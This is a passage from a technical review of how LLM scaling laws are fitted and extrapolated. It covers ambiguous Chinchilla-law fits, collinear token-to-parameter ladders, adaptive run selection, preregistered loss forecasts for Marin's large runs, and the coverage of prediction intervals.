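They started from the standard fit of the Chinchilla law to each of four ladders and searched for other settings that fitted at least as well. For each ladder, they kept the two settings that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these two settings by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

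These factors look less extreme when converted into loss. For two laws with the same floor and a compute exponent of 0.15, a 14-fold gap in compute corresponds to a 33% gap in reducible loss, and a 146-fold gap to 53%. For a model 0.2 nats above its floor, these are gaps of about 0.07 and 0.11 nats. Such a forecast would still be of little use to a developer choosing between runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

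Some of the disagreement comes from poor searches for the best fit. The standard fits missed the true minimum by 2% to 180%, so the comparison accepted any fit up to that far from the best. An excess of 2% is close to the edge of a 95% interval for ladders of this size. But an excess of 180% would lower the log-likelihood by more than 80 units, and the data would firmly reject most of the fits accepted under that limit. Starting the recipe from more points usually narrowed the range of predictions. The width of that range also need not match the error of the fit a careful team picks. The Delphi team's own forecast, for example, was accurate to 0.2%.

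### A synthetic ladder with a certified answer

To test whether fits disagree because the data are ambiguous or because the search missed the best fit, Mlodozeniec and Frei built a synthetic ladder of runs for which they could prove how good the best fit was. The true loss followed a power law with no floor, with an exponent of 0.47 up to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP and 0.33 beyond it. They drew ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, added 2% noise, and fitted L = E + A/C^α. When extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, two fits whose fitting losses differed by less than 0.12% disagreed by a factor of 74.6 on the compute needed to reach a given loss. All fits within 1% of the minimum fitting loss predicted losses between 0.120 and 0.239 at that scale.

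The example is deliberately ambiguous, and its losses fall from about 9.4 to 0.3, far more steeply than a language model's. It also shows that the true loss can lie outside such an envelope when the fitted formula is wrong, because the envelope covers only the fits which that formula allows. By the formula that generated the data, the true loss at that scale is 0.045, so every near-optimal fit is between 2.7 and 5.3 times too high. Within the data, the fitted floor has a similar effect to the true change of exponent, but beyond the data it flattens the curve while the true loss keeps falling. Checking the residuals would have revealed the problem here, because the best fit misses the ten losses by about 6% on average, three times the noise.

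### Ruling out whole regions of constants

The guarantee behind the synthetic result comes from branch and bound, a method that rules out regions of constants without testing every point in them. For a law with one input, it works as follows:

1. Rewrite the law so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss. With s = ln(x/x_min), where x_min is the scale of the smallest run, the law becomes L = E + C·r^s. Here C is the size of the power-law term at the smallest run, and r = e^−α.
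2. Choose a range for each constant. Together the ranges form a box, and the method finds the best fit within it.
3. Compute the predictions at the box's lowest corner and highest corner. Every fit in the box predicts a loss between these two values for each run. If a measured loss lies outside that interval, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the interval. Adding up these unavoidable errors gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.
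4. Keep the best fit found so far, using the corners as trial fits, and discard any box whose lower bound is worse.
5. Halve the box with the smallest lower bound along its widest side, and repeat. Stop when the best fit is within the tolerance of the smallest remaining bound.

In the five-run ladder, for example, one calculation rules out the whole box of fits with E between 1.0 and 1.2 and C between 1.0 and 1.5. These fits predict at most 2.7 nats at x = 1, where the measured loss is 3.80, so all of them are at least 1.1 nats too low, whatever their exponent.

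A variant of this search finds the envelope, the range of losses that near-optimal fits predict at the target scale. To find the highest forecast, it takes the boxes in descending order of the highest loss their fits could predict. It discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal fit and splits the rest until the top box contains only near-optimal fits, within a small tolerance. A second search finds the lowest forecast by taking the boxes in ascending order of the lowest loss their fits could predict. Each search took at most 45 seconds for the three-constant synthetic law.

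In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the computation by 8 with three constants and by 32 with five. Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify the best five-constant fit on each real ladder, but not the envelope around it at the tolerances they needed. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore come from a local search with 20 starting points, which can miss extreme fits, so the true range for the same threshold is at least as wide.

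The guarantees also hold only inside the chosen box and for the losses as measured. Each loss came from one run with one seed. Repeating the whole ladder would shift both the best fit and the envelope, so an envelope at a fixed 1% tolerance is not a confidence interval, and with ten runs it is much too narrow to be one.

### When every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters

Mlodozeniec and Frei leave open which features of a ladder make the near-optimal region wide. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) identify one such feature, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Many teams train every model in a ladder at the same ratio, often 20, because that is roughly the best ratio for a single model. This makes it almost impossible to separate the effects of model size and amount of data.

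Suppose every run has D = kN. The Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B·k^−β/N^β

Both terms now depend only on N, so they rise and fall together. If the exponents are equal, the terms merge:

L = E + ψ/N^α, with ψ = A + B·k^−α

The runs determine ψ but not how it divides between A and B. The three laws in the table all have α = β = 0.35 and agree exactly on every run with 20 tokens per parameter. The loss columns are for a model with 1 billion parameters.

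| A | B | Loss above the floor, 20 tokens per parameter | Loss above the floor, 100 tokens per parameter | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,711 | 0.85 | 0.56 | about 900 |
| 500 | 1,997 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 571 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.2 |

All three laws give the same forecast for a larger model at 20 tokens per parameter, so a ladder of this kind can still predict losses at that ratio. It is useless for choosing a ratio, which is what many people fit the Chinchilla law to do.

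Real exponents differ a little, and only that gap distinguishes the terms. Raising A slightly changes each run's predicted loss in proportion to N^−α, while raising B changes it in proportion to N^−α·N^(α−β). The extra factor, N^(α−β), is close to 1 + (α − β)·ln N when the gap is small. If A rises and B falls so that the shared part cancels, the predictions change in proportion to the gap, and the sum of squared errors changes in proportion to its square. The condition number measures how much more steeply the sum of squares rises in the best-determined direction than in the worst. For A and B it grows as 1/(α − β)², so halving the gap quadruples it.

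Hoffmann's group published exponents with a gap of 0.06, and the factor N^0.06 changes by only 32% across a 100-fold range of sizes. Kricheli and colleagues calculate a condition number between 1,000 and 10,000 for A and B on a ladder of 14 sizes. Epoch AI's refit has a gap of 0.018, which would make that condition number about 11 times as large. The conditioning is even worse when the fit must also estimate the exponents and the floor. In numerical calculations by Kricheli and colleagues, the condition number for all five constants grows as the inverse sixth power of the gap, and the confidence interval for A is about 10,000 times as wide as the interval for ψ.

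Other formulas have the same weakness to different degrees. In Kaplan's formula, the exponents inside the bracket are 0.8 for the size term and 1 for the data term, so the gap is 0.2 and the condition number is lower. The problem is worse for a law with an extra term that multiplies powers of N and D, because on a single line that term also nearly duplicates the others.

### How many published ladders have enough variety?

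Kricheli and colleagues derived a test that a team can apply before training anything. Suppose the ladder uses several ratios k, with the same model sizes at each. The condition number for A and B stays below about 100 if

variance of k^−β ≥ (1 + average of k^−2β)² / 100

where the variance and average are taken over the ratios. For ratios of 20 and 400 with β = 0.28, the left side is 0.0151 and the right side is 0.0123, so the design passes. Ratios of 20 and 100 reach only about half the required variance. A single ratio has no variance and always fails.

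Of 206 candidate papers, 24 had fitted a law in both N and D to runs whose ratios could be recovered. Eleven of these designs meet the requirement and 13 don't, including three with a single ratio. DeepMind's runs for Chinchilla have ratios from 0.04 to 341 and reach 5.5 times the requirement. A ladder of models from the open OLMo family has ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 and reaches 47% of it. By the same formula, Apple's DCLM ladder, with five ratios from 10 to 160, reaches about 77%.

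The verdicts are rough. The derivation assumes the same sizes at every ratio, which is true of only six of the 24 designs. All six fail, so the test is a heuristic for every design that passes. The formula also ignores the factor N^(α−β), which can change the condition number severalfold. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail by the formula, but an exact calculation on the ten sizes in one of Kricheli and colleagues' experiments gives a condition number of 80, which meets the target. The condition number also depends on the units. Doubling or halving every ratio, as a change in the unit of data would, reverses one verdict each way. Most of the failing designs miss the target by less than a factor of four. For those, Kricheli and colleagues conclude that the split between size and data is weakly determined but the fit is still usable.

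### What spread-out runs gained in practice

Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five collections of text. They compared two designs with about 120 runs each. The "collinear" design paired ten model sizes with twelve fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, between 1 and 5. The "non-collinear" design paired the same ten sizes with twelve dataset sizes, from 10 million to 276 million tokens, so its ratios ranged from about 0.2 to 55. They fitted four laws to each design and tested the predictions on held-out models that were slightly larger or were trained on slightly more data.

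The non-collinear design predicted the held-out losses better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with an average error of 0.156 nats against 0.237 for the collinear design. The collinear design had the higher average R² on the runs used for fitting, at 0.985 against 0.953. A good fit to runs with similar ratios therefore did not reliably indicate accuracy elsewhere.

The figure of 97.3% overstates the evidence, because the 1,500 comparisons all reuse the same trained models and consist of 50 combinations of text, law and stage of training, each repeated with 30 random seeds for the fitting program. The non-collinear design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations, which is still a clear result for these models. But the two designs differ in both range of ratios and layout, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of collinearity. The advantage shrank when the designs had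 equal numbers of runs and the collinear one used between one and twelve ratios. Among the collinear designs that failed the test, the spread-out alternative won 68.5% of comparisons for the Chinchilla law and 57.4% for a related law with an outer power.

The theory explains only part of the advantage. Kricheli and colleagues prove that spread-out runs predict better than runs at a single ratio if the formula is right and the exponents are close enough. They do not prove this for a design with twelve ratios, and they write that the variance mechanism alone does not explain why that design predicted better. With Kaplan's formula, the collinear fits did badly because the formula had the wrong shape, and the narrow range of ratios made this worse.

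The evidence from larger models is weaker. On ten public releases of training losses, spread-out subsets did better than collinear subsets of equal size in 50% of comparisons. On the five releases made up of fully trained runs, they did better in 47%. None of the subsets from those five releases passed the test for models of 1 billion parameters or more, so the comparison has not yet been made at that scale.

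Better predictions near the data also do not guarantee reliable exponents. On the Wikipedia runs, the collinear fit implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the non-collinear fit implied C^0.68. The non-collinear fit had a floor of exactly zero, the lowest value the program allowed, which suggests these small runs could not determine the floor either.

### Why a different criterion does not separate the terms

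Least squares, the Huber loss, absolute error and quantile regression all score a law by comparing its predicted losses with the measured ones. For any run at 20 tokens per parameter, the three laws in the table predict the same loss, so each criterion gives all three the same score. Weighting the runs doesn't break the tie, because each run has the same error, and so the same weighted error, under all three laws.

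Kricheli and colleagues prove a version of this for exponents that are close but unequal. For any smooth criterion whose weights stay between two positive limits, the condition number grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. This covers weighted least squares, fits to the logarithm of the loss, and the Huber loss when all errors are below its threshold. The threshold in the Chinchilla recipe is so low that most errors exceed it, so the proof doesn't strictly apply there, but the argument from equal predictions still does.

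A better search doesn't help either. Variable projection and branch and bound find the minimum more reliably, but the minimum lies in a nearly flat valley where all points fit almost equally well. A Bayesian prior would favour one point, but the fitted split between A and B would then reflect the prior more than the runs. A team whose runs all share one ratio can instead fit the reduced law and report the exponent, the floor and ψ. This requires at least three model sizes, and the law is valid only for forecasts at that ratio.

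### Varying the ratio

The most direct remedy is to train some models at a very different ratio of tokens to parameters. In the example with three laws, their predictions for the billion-parameter model at 100 tokens per parameter differ by 0.08 to 0.23 nats, many times the usual seed noise, so one run there would tell them apart. Kricheli and colleagues recommend choosing two ratios far apart, dividing the runs equally between them, and spacing the model sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the lower ratio is 20 and β is 0.28, the upper one should be at least 13.4 times as large, or about 270. They also advise calculating the exact condition number from the planned values of N and D, which takes precedence over the simple test when the two disagree.

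Intermediate ratios reduce the variance, so two ratios are nearly the best choice if the formula is right. But with only two, the analyst is unlikely to discover that it is wrong. Kricheli and colleagues suggest adding a third ratio to check the formula when the budget allows. This matters because a wide spread of ratios includes runs where the additive Chinchilla law fits worst, as the five Chinchilla runs with very little text showed.

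Fixed-compute sweeps, as in the parabola method, vary the ratio automatically. A sweep from a quarter of the best size to four times that size changes the ratio 256-fold. Three of the four ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied consist of such sweeps, and the fourth uses five ratios. Their forecasts still disagreed by a factor of 14 or more at a ratio of 20, which is well within the data. Varying the ratio separates A from B but does much less to separate the floor from the exponents.

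### Widening the range of scale

The bend that locates the floor is easier to measure over a longer range. The table compares four versions of the five-run ladder, all with random noise of 0.005 nats and the correct formula. It gives the standard error of the forecast at x = 10^7 as a compute-equivalent factor.

| Ladder | Total compute | Standard error of exponent | Standard error of floor | Error of forecast |
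|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs, x = 1 to 10^4 | 1 | 0.0033 | 0.024 | 1.6× |
| Five runs, x = 0.01 to 10^4 | 0.9 | 0.0010 | 0.012 | 1.3× |
| Five runs, x = 1 to 10^6 | 93 | 0.0021 | 0.012 | 1.2× |
| The first ladder repeated with five seeds | 5 | 0.0015 | 0.011 | 1.2× |

Repeating small runs with different seeds reduces noise and takes much less compute than training a large run, but it doesn't correct any error in the formula. Adding even smaller runs takes almost no compute, but the formula is least reliable and tuning is hardest at those sizes. The large run takes 93 times as much compute as the repeated runs. It reduces the extrapolation from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10, and its loss can be used to test the formula close to the target.

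### Letting the candidate fits choose the runs

Instead of planning the whole ladder in advance, a team can choose each run according to what the earlier ones left uncertain. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, do this with a method called SL². The team starts with a list of possible runs, the cost of each, and a target region of large models whose losses it wants to predict. The method then works in a loop:

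1. Train the cheapest few runs, about 2.5 for each constant in the law (12 or 13 for the Chinchilla law).
2. Fit the law from 64 starting points and keep the distinct solutions that match the data well.
3. Measure the uncertainty of the forecasts in the target region. One part is the spread around each solution, and the other is the disagreement between solutions.
4. For every run still on the list, estimate how much its result would reduce that uncertainty, and divide by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4.
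5. Train the run with the highest score, add its loss to the data, and return to step 2 until the budget is gone.

Li and colleagues tested SL² on 65 laws for eight kinds of scaling problem, using runs that other groups had already trained. On the Farseer runs, SL² reached an R² of 0.93 in the target region with 10% of the compute. A fit to all 404 runs reached 0.91, and a fit to randomly chosen runs with the same 10% of the compute reached 0.79. Across the eight problems, SL² averaged 0.79 and fits to all the data averaged about 0.71. SL² used 10% of the compute on six of the problems and 50% on the other two.

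A selection of runs can beat the full dataset because the formulas are only approximately right. Low-compute runs far from the target pull the fit towards a region where the curve has a different shape. Dropping all of them is not enough, since fitting only the half of the runs that used more compute gave an average of 0.61, and fitting only the other half gave 0.32.

Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing runs to improve the target forecasts. V-optimal design, a classical method that reduces the variance of those forecasts around a single best fit, scored within 0.04 of SL² on every problem at the largest budget. D-optimal design, which tries to determine the constants as precisely as possible, did worse on most problems. On the harder problem with the fewest candidate runs, a law for models with most of their parameters removed, it scored 0.19 against 0.53 for SL². Removing the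 spread around each solution from the score SL² uses to choose runs also hurt it more than removing the disagreement between solutions. This fits one long valley of near-optimal constants better than several separate valleys.

SL² chooses runs that distinguish between versions of the same formula, so it is not designed to test the formula itself. Li and colleagues warn that it may fail if the loss changes behaviour abruptly beyond the pilot runs. Its score also accounts for only the next run, whereas most teams train many runs at once. A team can reduce both problems by reserving part of the budget for a few runs that the method did not choose, including one as close to the target scale as possible.

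## Do extrapolations hold when the large run is trained?

Near-optimal fits to the same ladder of small runs can give estimates that differ more than tenfold for the compute needed to reach a given loss. A team forecasts with only one of these fits, and training the large run shows how far off the forecast was. In the few public tests, loss forecasts usually came within about 1% of the actual loss when the large run used the same recipe as the small ones. Error bars are harder to trust, because the usual methods for computing them check a law only in the range that the small runs cover.

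### Forecasts published before training

A team preregisters a forecast by publishing it before the result exists, so that nobody can adjust the formula or drop runs that don't fit afterwards. Marin, a project of the nonprofit Open Athena, preregisters forecasts for its large runs and publishes the training logs as they arrive.

Marin's Delphi suite contains 88 runs that share one recipe for the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) lists 81 runs of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP that were available for fitting and seven larger runs for testing: three seeds each at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and one run at 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin, the forecast for the 10^23 FLOP run came within 0.2%. That run used 333 times the compute of the largest fitted run. If the 81 smaller runs divide evenly over five budgets spaced about a factor of three apart, together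 they took about 7% of its compute.

One accurate forecast is weak evidence of the typical error. If Marin's method had errors with a standard deviation of 1%, it would land within 0.2% about one time in six. Li and Liu scored the Delphi team's earlier forecast on all seven runs and found an average error of 0.018 nats, which is under 1% of the loss but about four times the error at 10^23. If both figures use the same measure of loss, the forecast was less accurate on average for the six smaller runs than for the largest. This can happen when the fitted curve crosses the true one near the target.

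The second preregistered forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active on each token. Percy Liang, one of Marin's founders, gave the forecast loss as 2.252 nats in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (May 2026). The run beat the forecast. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1% of it, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25 nats. With a compute exponent of 0.15, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 20% more compute if the irreducible loss is 1.5 nats and 40% more if it is 1.8.

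Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that a third large run, with 67 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, also finished within 1% of its target. If Marin's errors were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 3%, the probability of the three results, one within 0.2% and two within 1%, would be about 0.4%. With a standard deviation of 1%, it would be 7%. These results therefore suggest typical errors of about 1% or less for this team and its recipes.

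The largest test is harder to interpret. In August 2026 Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave a forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's final loss on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on many kinds of text. Because the team planned to improve the model during training, the announcement called the forecast a lower bound on performance, so a better result than expected cannot count against the scaling law. The changes were large. According to Dial's account of the run, which finished on 5 November, the team changed the data mixture twice and extended the context (the amount of text the model processes at once) twice, from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. Any gap between the forecast and the final score would combine the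 law's error with the effects of these changes.

Li and Liu compared the early part of this run with Marin's law, L = 1.5 + A/C^α, which the team had fitted to four smaller runs at each stage of training. Over 14 evaluations between 4% and 15% of the way through training, the law's average error was 0.058 nats, or about 2.6% of the loss. If the law's floor is right and the exponent is 0.15, this error is equivalent to a factor of 1.7 in compute. Hall had written during this period that the run was "lining up with our predictions", which is a fair description of the loss curve's shape but overstates the accuracy of a forecast that someone might use to choose a compute budget. The error at the end of training could be smaller.

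Li and Liu's own forecast did better, with an average error of 0.022 nats. They used TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting missing values in tables, and gave it the four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large one. Without the data from the large run, its error was 0.079 nats, worse than Marin's. The early data therefore affected the error more than the choice between these two predictors did. On the seven Delphi test runs, using the first 20% of a run cut the average error on the rest by 56%, although it helped in only four of the seven.

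### Held-out runs from finished ladders

Most tests of extrapolation are retrospective. Researchers take a finished set of runs, hold out the largest, fit a law to the rest and score its predictions.

Videau and colleagues tested extrapolation on the 404 Farseer runs. They sorted the runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight with the most compute in each group, and fitted each law once to all the remaining runs. They used the same fitting criterion and search program for every law, so most of the difference in accuracy should come from the formulas. On the 112 held-out runs, the average error was 0.60% for Skaling, 0.80% for the nine-constant Farseer law and 2.34% for the additive Chinchilla law. A power law with a floor, fitted separately to each group, is close to what many developers use, and its average error was 0.99%. In the groups near the best ratio of tokens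 to parameters, it was more accurate than Skaling, with an error of 0.77% compared with 0.88%.

Skaling's advantage was less consistent on runs that were larger in both parameters and tokens. Videau and colleagues had seven such runs for Farseer, with 2.3 to 25 billion parameters, and three for SK-Grid, their own set of 134 runs. They repeated the test after fitting only the low-compute edges of each grid, meaning the smallest models at every token count and the shortest runs at every model size. The table gives the average percentage error on the largest runs.

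| Law | Farseer, all fitting runs | Farseer, cheap edges | SK-Grid, all fitting runs | SK-Grid, cheap edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.46 | 9.82 | 5.17 | 14.63 |
| Farseer | 2.43 | 2.37 | 3.98 | 4.64 |
| Skaling | 2.31 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.15 |

With all the fitting runs, the three laws perform almost equally well on Farseer, where an error of 2.4% corresponds to about a twofold change in compute for a model with a loss of 2.3 and a floor of 1.8. On SK-Grid, Skaling is much better. The Chinchilla law's errors on the low-compute edges show that the formula and the choice of runs interact, because the edges contain the unbalanced runs that an additive law fits worst. Its R² on held-out runs inside the range was above 0.99 for both full grids, so a good fit there did not rule out large extrapolation errors.

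These tests also don't extrapolate very far. The largest Farseer test run used at most about 17 times as much compute as the largest run in the grid, and the SK-Grid test runs used about ten times as much. A retrospective test went further, using 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP of training on small models to accurately predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute. Most of that extrapolation was towards longer training, at more than 600 tokens per parameter, so it is weaker evidence about how loss changes with model size.

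Retrospective tests are weaker than preregistered ones because researchers can see the answers while they choose a method. Li and Liu tried TabPFN on Delphi's seven large runs, and its average error was 0.009 nats when it predicted the deviation from a fitted Chinchilla law and 0.053 nats when it predicted the loss directly. They published both numbers, but publishing only the first would have made the method look about six times as accurate as publishing only the second. Comparisons between formulas have a similar problem because the groups running them also designed one of the competing laws. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that their Farseer law fitted better than earlier laws, and Videau's group then found that its own law usually beat Farseer. Videau's group tried several optimisers on Farseer, including its designers' own procedure, and none improved the fit much, but no neutral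 group has repeated the comparison.

### A good forecast and a wide envelope from the same ladder

Mlodozeniec and Frei found that fits to each of four ladders, including Delphi, disagree about compute by a factor of at least 14. For Delphi, they compared the fits at 300 times the ladder's largest compute, or about 10^23 FLOP, which is almost exactly the size of the run that Marin predicted to within 0.2%.

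Part of the difference arises because one gap is measured in compute and the other in loss. With an exponent of 0.15 and a loss 0.5 nats above its floor, a 14-fold gap in compute corresponds to about 0.17 nats, or 7% of a loss of 2.3. The envelope around the forecast is therefore narrower than a factor of 14 suggests, but it is still more than 30 times as wide as Marin's error.

The rest of the difference depends on which fit a team chooses. Li and Liu fitted an ordinary Chinchilla law, with all five constants free, to the same 81 Delphi runs. Its average error on the seven large runs was 0.149 nats, eight times that of the Delphi team's own forecast. For a model 0.5 nats above its floor, an error of this size equals a factor of about 6 in compute if the forecast was too high and about 11 if it was too low. The wide envelope was therefore realistic, since an analyst who followed standard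 practice on this ladder could have missed by that much.

A team can narrow the range of forecasts by adding information that the runs do not contain. In its scaling law for the 535-billion-parameter model, Marin fixed the loss floor at 1.5 nats instead of fitting it, since the floor is the constant that small runs determine worst. This makes the fit stable, but any error in the assumed floor carries over directly into the forecast.

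A forecast can also be accurate 300 times beyond the fitted data when its fitted floor is wrong, because errors in the floor and exponent still largely cancel at that distance, as they did in the five-run ladder. Marin's success is therefore compatible with the very different floors that Lourie and colleagues got from separate samples of 128 small runs.

A scaling law's forecast also depends on the large run training as well as the small ones did, and Marin put a lot of work into ensuring that. Before launching the largest model, the team found a numerical fault that made the size of one matrix collapse in about one run in ten. It also found that raising one learning rate by 20% increased the largest gradient spike from about 6 to about 60 times the median. Dial writes that any large departure from the architecture of the two earlier mixture-of-experts models had to be justified, because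 it would give up the evidence that training was stable. Marin's record therefore applies to conservative designs. A company that changes its architecture, optimiser and data between the ladder and the large run should expect larger errors.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how many forecasts failed. Marin announces its forecasts, which makes a miss difficult to hide, but most developers make theirs privately and can choose which to publish. An average over only the published successes will understate the typical error, and outsiders cannot correct for this without knowing how many forecasts were made.

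### Do intervals from the fit cover the large run?

An interval's coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the true value, and it is often well below the stated level. In one simulation, 95% intervals from OLS contained only 61% of held-out points.

The standard OLS interval for a new run at scale u* is

forecast ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (u* − ū)²/Σ(u_j − ū)²)

where u is the logarithm of scale, s is the typical size of the residuals, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of runs. The 1 under the root is the noise in the new run, and the other terms are the uncertainty of the line, which grows with distance from the data. Two mistakes in using this formula are easy to make. The first is to omit the 1, which gives an interval for the curve instead of the run. In the middle of a five-run ladder, such a 95% interval contains a new run only about 58% of the time, even if s is known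 exactly. The second is to use the familiar multiplier of 1.96. With five runs and two fitted constants, t should be 3.18 because s is itself uncertain, and using 1.96 reduces the coverage to 86%.

Even a correctly calculated interval depends on the formula being right. The next table shows the OLS interval at increasing scales for a straight line fitted to the total loss in the five-run ladder, whose true law has a floor. The last column shows a conformal interval (explained below) calibrated on many runs spread evenly over the ladder's range.

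| Scale, relative to the largest run | True loss | 95% OLS interval | 90% conformal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.25 | 1.91 to 2.44 | 2.10 to 2.22 |
| 10× | 2.16 | 1.73 to 2.26 | 1.93 to 2.03 |
| 100× | 2.05 | 1.50 to 2.04 | 1.70 to 1.79 |
| 1,000× | 1.98 | 1.29 to 1.84 | 1.50 to 1.58 |

The OLS interval treats the line's systematic misfit as random noise, which makes it wide enough to cover the true loss at 10 times the largest run, but not at 100 times. Adding data makes the coverage worse. If the team repeated every run five times, the interval at 10 times would narrow and its upper end would fall to 2.09, below the true loss of 2.16.

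Bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the law to resampled runs, have the same limitation. They work for curves as well as lines and don't assume a shape for the noise. But every refit uses the same formula, so the spread of the forecasts doesn't reflect errors in the formula. It also omits the noise in the new run unless the analyst adds it. Small ladders are also a problem, since only about 4% of the resamples from a five-run ladder contain all five sizes, and about 10% contain just one or two, too few to fit a law with a floor.

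### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a law's past errors instead of a theory of its noise. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Fit the law to some of the runs.
2. Use it to predict m other runs, called the calibration runs, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position (m + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, for a 90% interval.
4. Add and subtract that error from any new forecast.

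Suppose nine calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the ten is equally likely. The new run's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it is the largest one time in ten. An interval that extends above and below the prediction by the largest of the nine calibration errors therefore covers the new run at least 90% of the time. If the runs are exchangeable, this is true even when the formula is badly wrong or the noise has an unusual distribution. In the simulation where the OLS intervals covered 61%, conformal intervals set for 90% covered 89.7%, as expected if the held-out points resembled the calibration points.

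The guarantee holds on average over runs of the kind used for calibration, so coverage can still be poor at particular scales. It also requires more runs than can be set aside from many ladders. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration runs, and four can guarantee at most 80% coverage.

A run much larger than any in the ladder is not exchangeable with the smaller ones, so the conformal coverage guarantee no longer applies. In the table, the conformal interval covers 90% of runs within the ladder's range, where the straight line's errors are below 3%. At twice the size of the largest run, the error is 4.2% and the interval misses the result. The right formula helps but does not restore 90% coverage. If the ladder's five runs have noise of 0.005 nats and the fit includes the floor, a 90% conformal interval calibrated at the same five scales would be about ±0.010 nats. At 1,000 times the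 largest run, the typical error is about 0.014 nats, so the interval would cover the new run only a little over half the time.

Statisticians have extended the method to new points that are distributed differently from the calibration points, by giving more weight to the calibration points that most resemble the new ones. This requires some calibration points in the region of the forecast. A real extrapolation has none, so the valid interval is infinitely wide.

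A more practical approach is to hold out the largest runs, fit the rest, and measure the errors at 10 or 30 times the largest fitted scale. These errors are a better guide to extrapolation than errors within the fitted range, but the range of available runs limits how far the test can extrapolate. Delphi's 81 fitted runs span a factor of only 100 in compute, so holding some of them out could not test the 333-fold extrapolation that Marin attempted.

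Forecast intervals can instead be calibrated on whole projects, using one error from each past forecast of a large run. Marin's three completed forecasts have errors of at most 1%. If the next forecast were exchangeable with them, there would be at least a 75% chance that its error was no larger than the largest of the three. A 90% interval would need nine comparable projects. Exchangeability is also doubtful for the 535-billion-parameter model because its data and context changed during training.

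Li and Liu did publish an interval for that model. Its nominal 90% range covered all 14 early evaluations, but these come from one run and one forecast, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be. The range for the final loss was 1.85 to 2.46 nats. If the floor is 1.5 nats and the exponent is 0.15, reaching the lower end takes about 800 times as much compute as reaching the upper end, so the range is too wide to help choose a budget.

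## Do forecasts of frontier AI survive a change of fitting method?

Marin chose the compute for its large runs and then used a scaling law to predict their loss. Many forecasts of frontier AI use the same kind of law to estimate compute instead. Some solve for the compute needed to reach a target loss, and others compare two laws to find how much compute better algorithms save. Both calculations involve dividing by a small exponent, so a modest change in the fit can change the answer greatly.

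### Three fits to the Chinchilla runs

With the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, the Chinchilla law reduces to

L = E + K/C^a, with a = αβ/(α + β)

where K depends on A, B and the two exponents. Solving for compute gives

C = (K/(L − E))^(1/a)

The Chinchilla runs have been fitted with three sets of constants: DeepMind's published set (unrounded here), Epoch AI's refit to 240 runs, and its refit to all 245, including the five runs with very little text. Besiroglu and colleagues printed all three sets. The forecasts in this table, which they did not publish, come from putting each set into the two formulas above.

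| | Published | 240 runs | 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.89 |
| Compute exponent a | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.196 |
| Loss at 10^21 FLOP | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Loss at 10^27 FLOP | 1.76 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Compute for a loss of 2.00 | 8 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Compute for a loss of 1.95 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Compute for a loss of 1.85 | 6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^27 | impossible |

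The three laws are nearly the same within the range of the data. At 10^27 FLOP, about 1,700 times Chinchilla's compute, their predicted losses differ by 0.15 nats, or 9%. The compute they predict for a loss of 1.95 differs by a factor of about 90. Depending on the law, reaching a loss of 1.85 takes fairly little compute, takes an extremely large amount, or is impossible.

The loss changes little because most of it is an irreducible floor and the rest falls slowly as compute grows. Under the 240-run law, going from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.014 nats, so a gap of that size between two forecasts corresponds to a tenfold difference in compute.

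The floors differ by more than the total losses do, because the reducible losses differ in the opposite direction. At 10^27 FLOP, the 240-run law's floor is 0.124 nats higher than the published law's and its reducible loss is 0.029 nats lower, so its total loss is 0.095 nats higher. For the 245-run law, the floor is 0.197 nats higher and the reducible loss is 0.043 nats lower, so the total is 0.154 nats higher.

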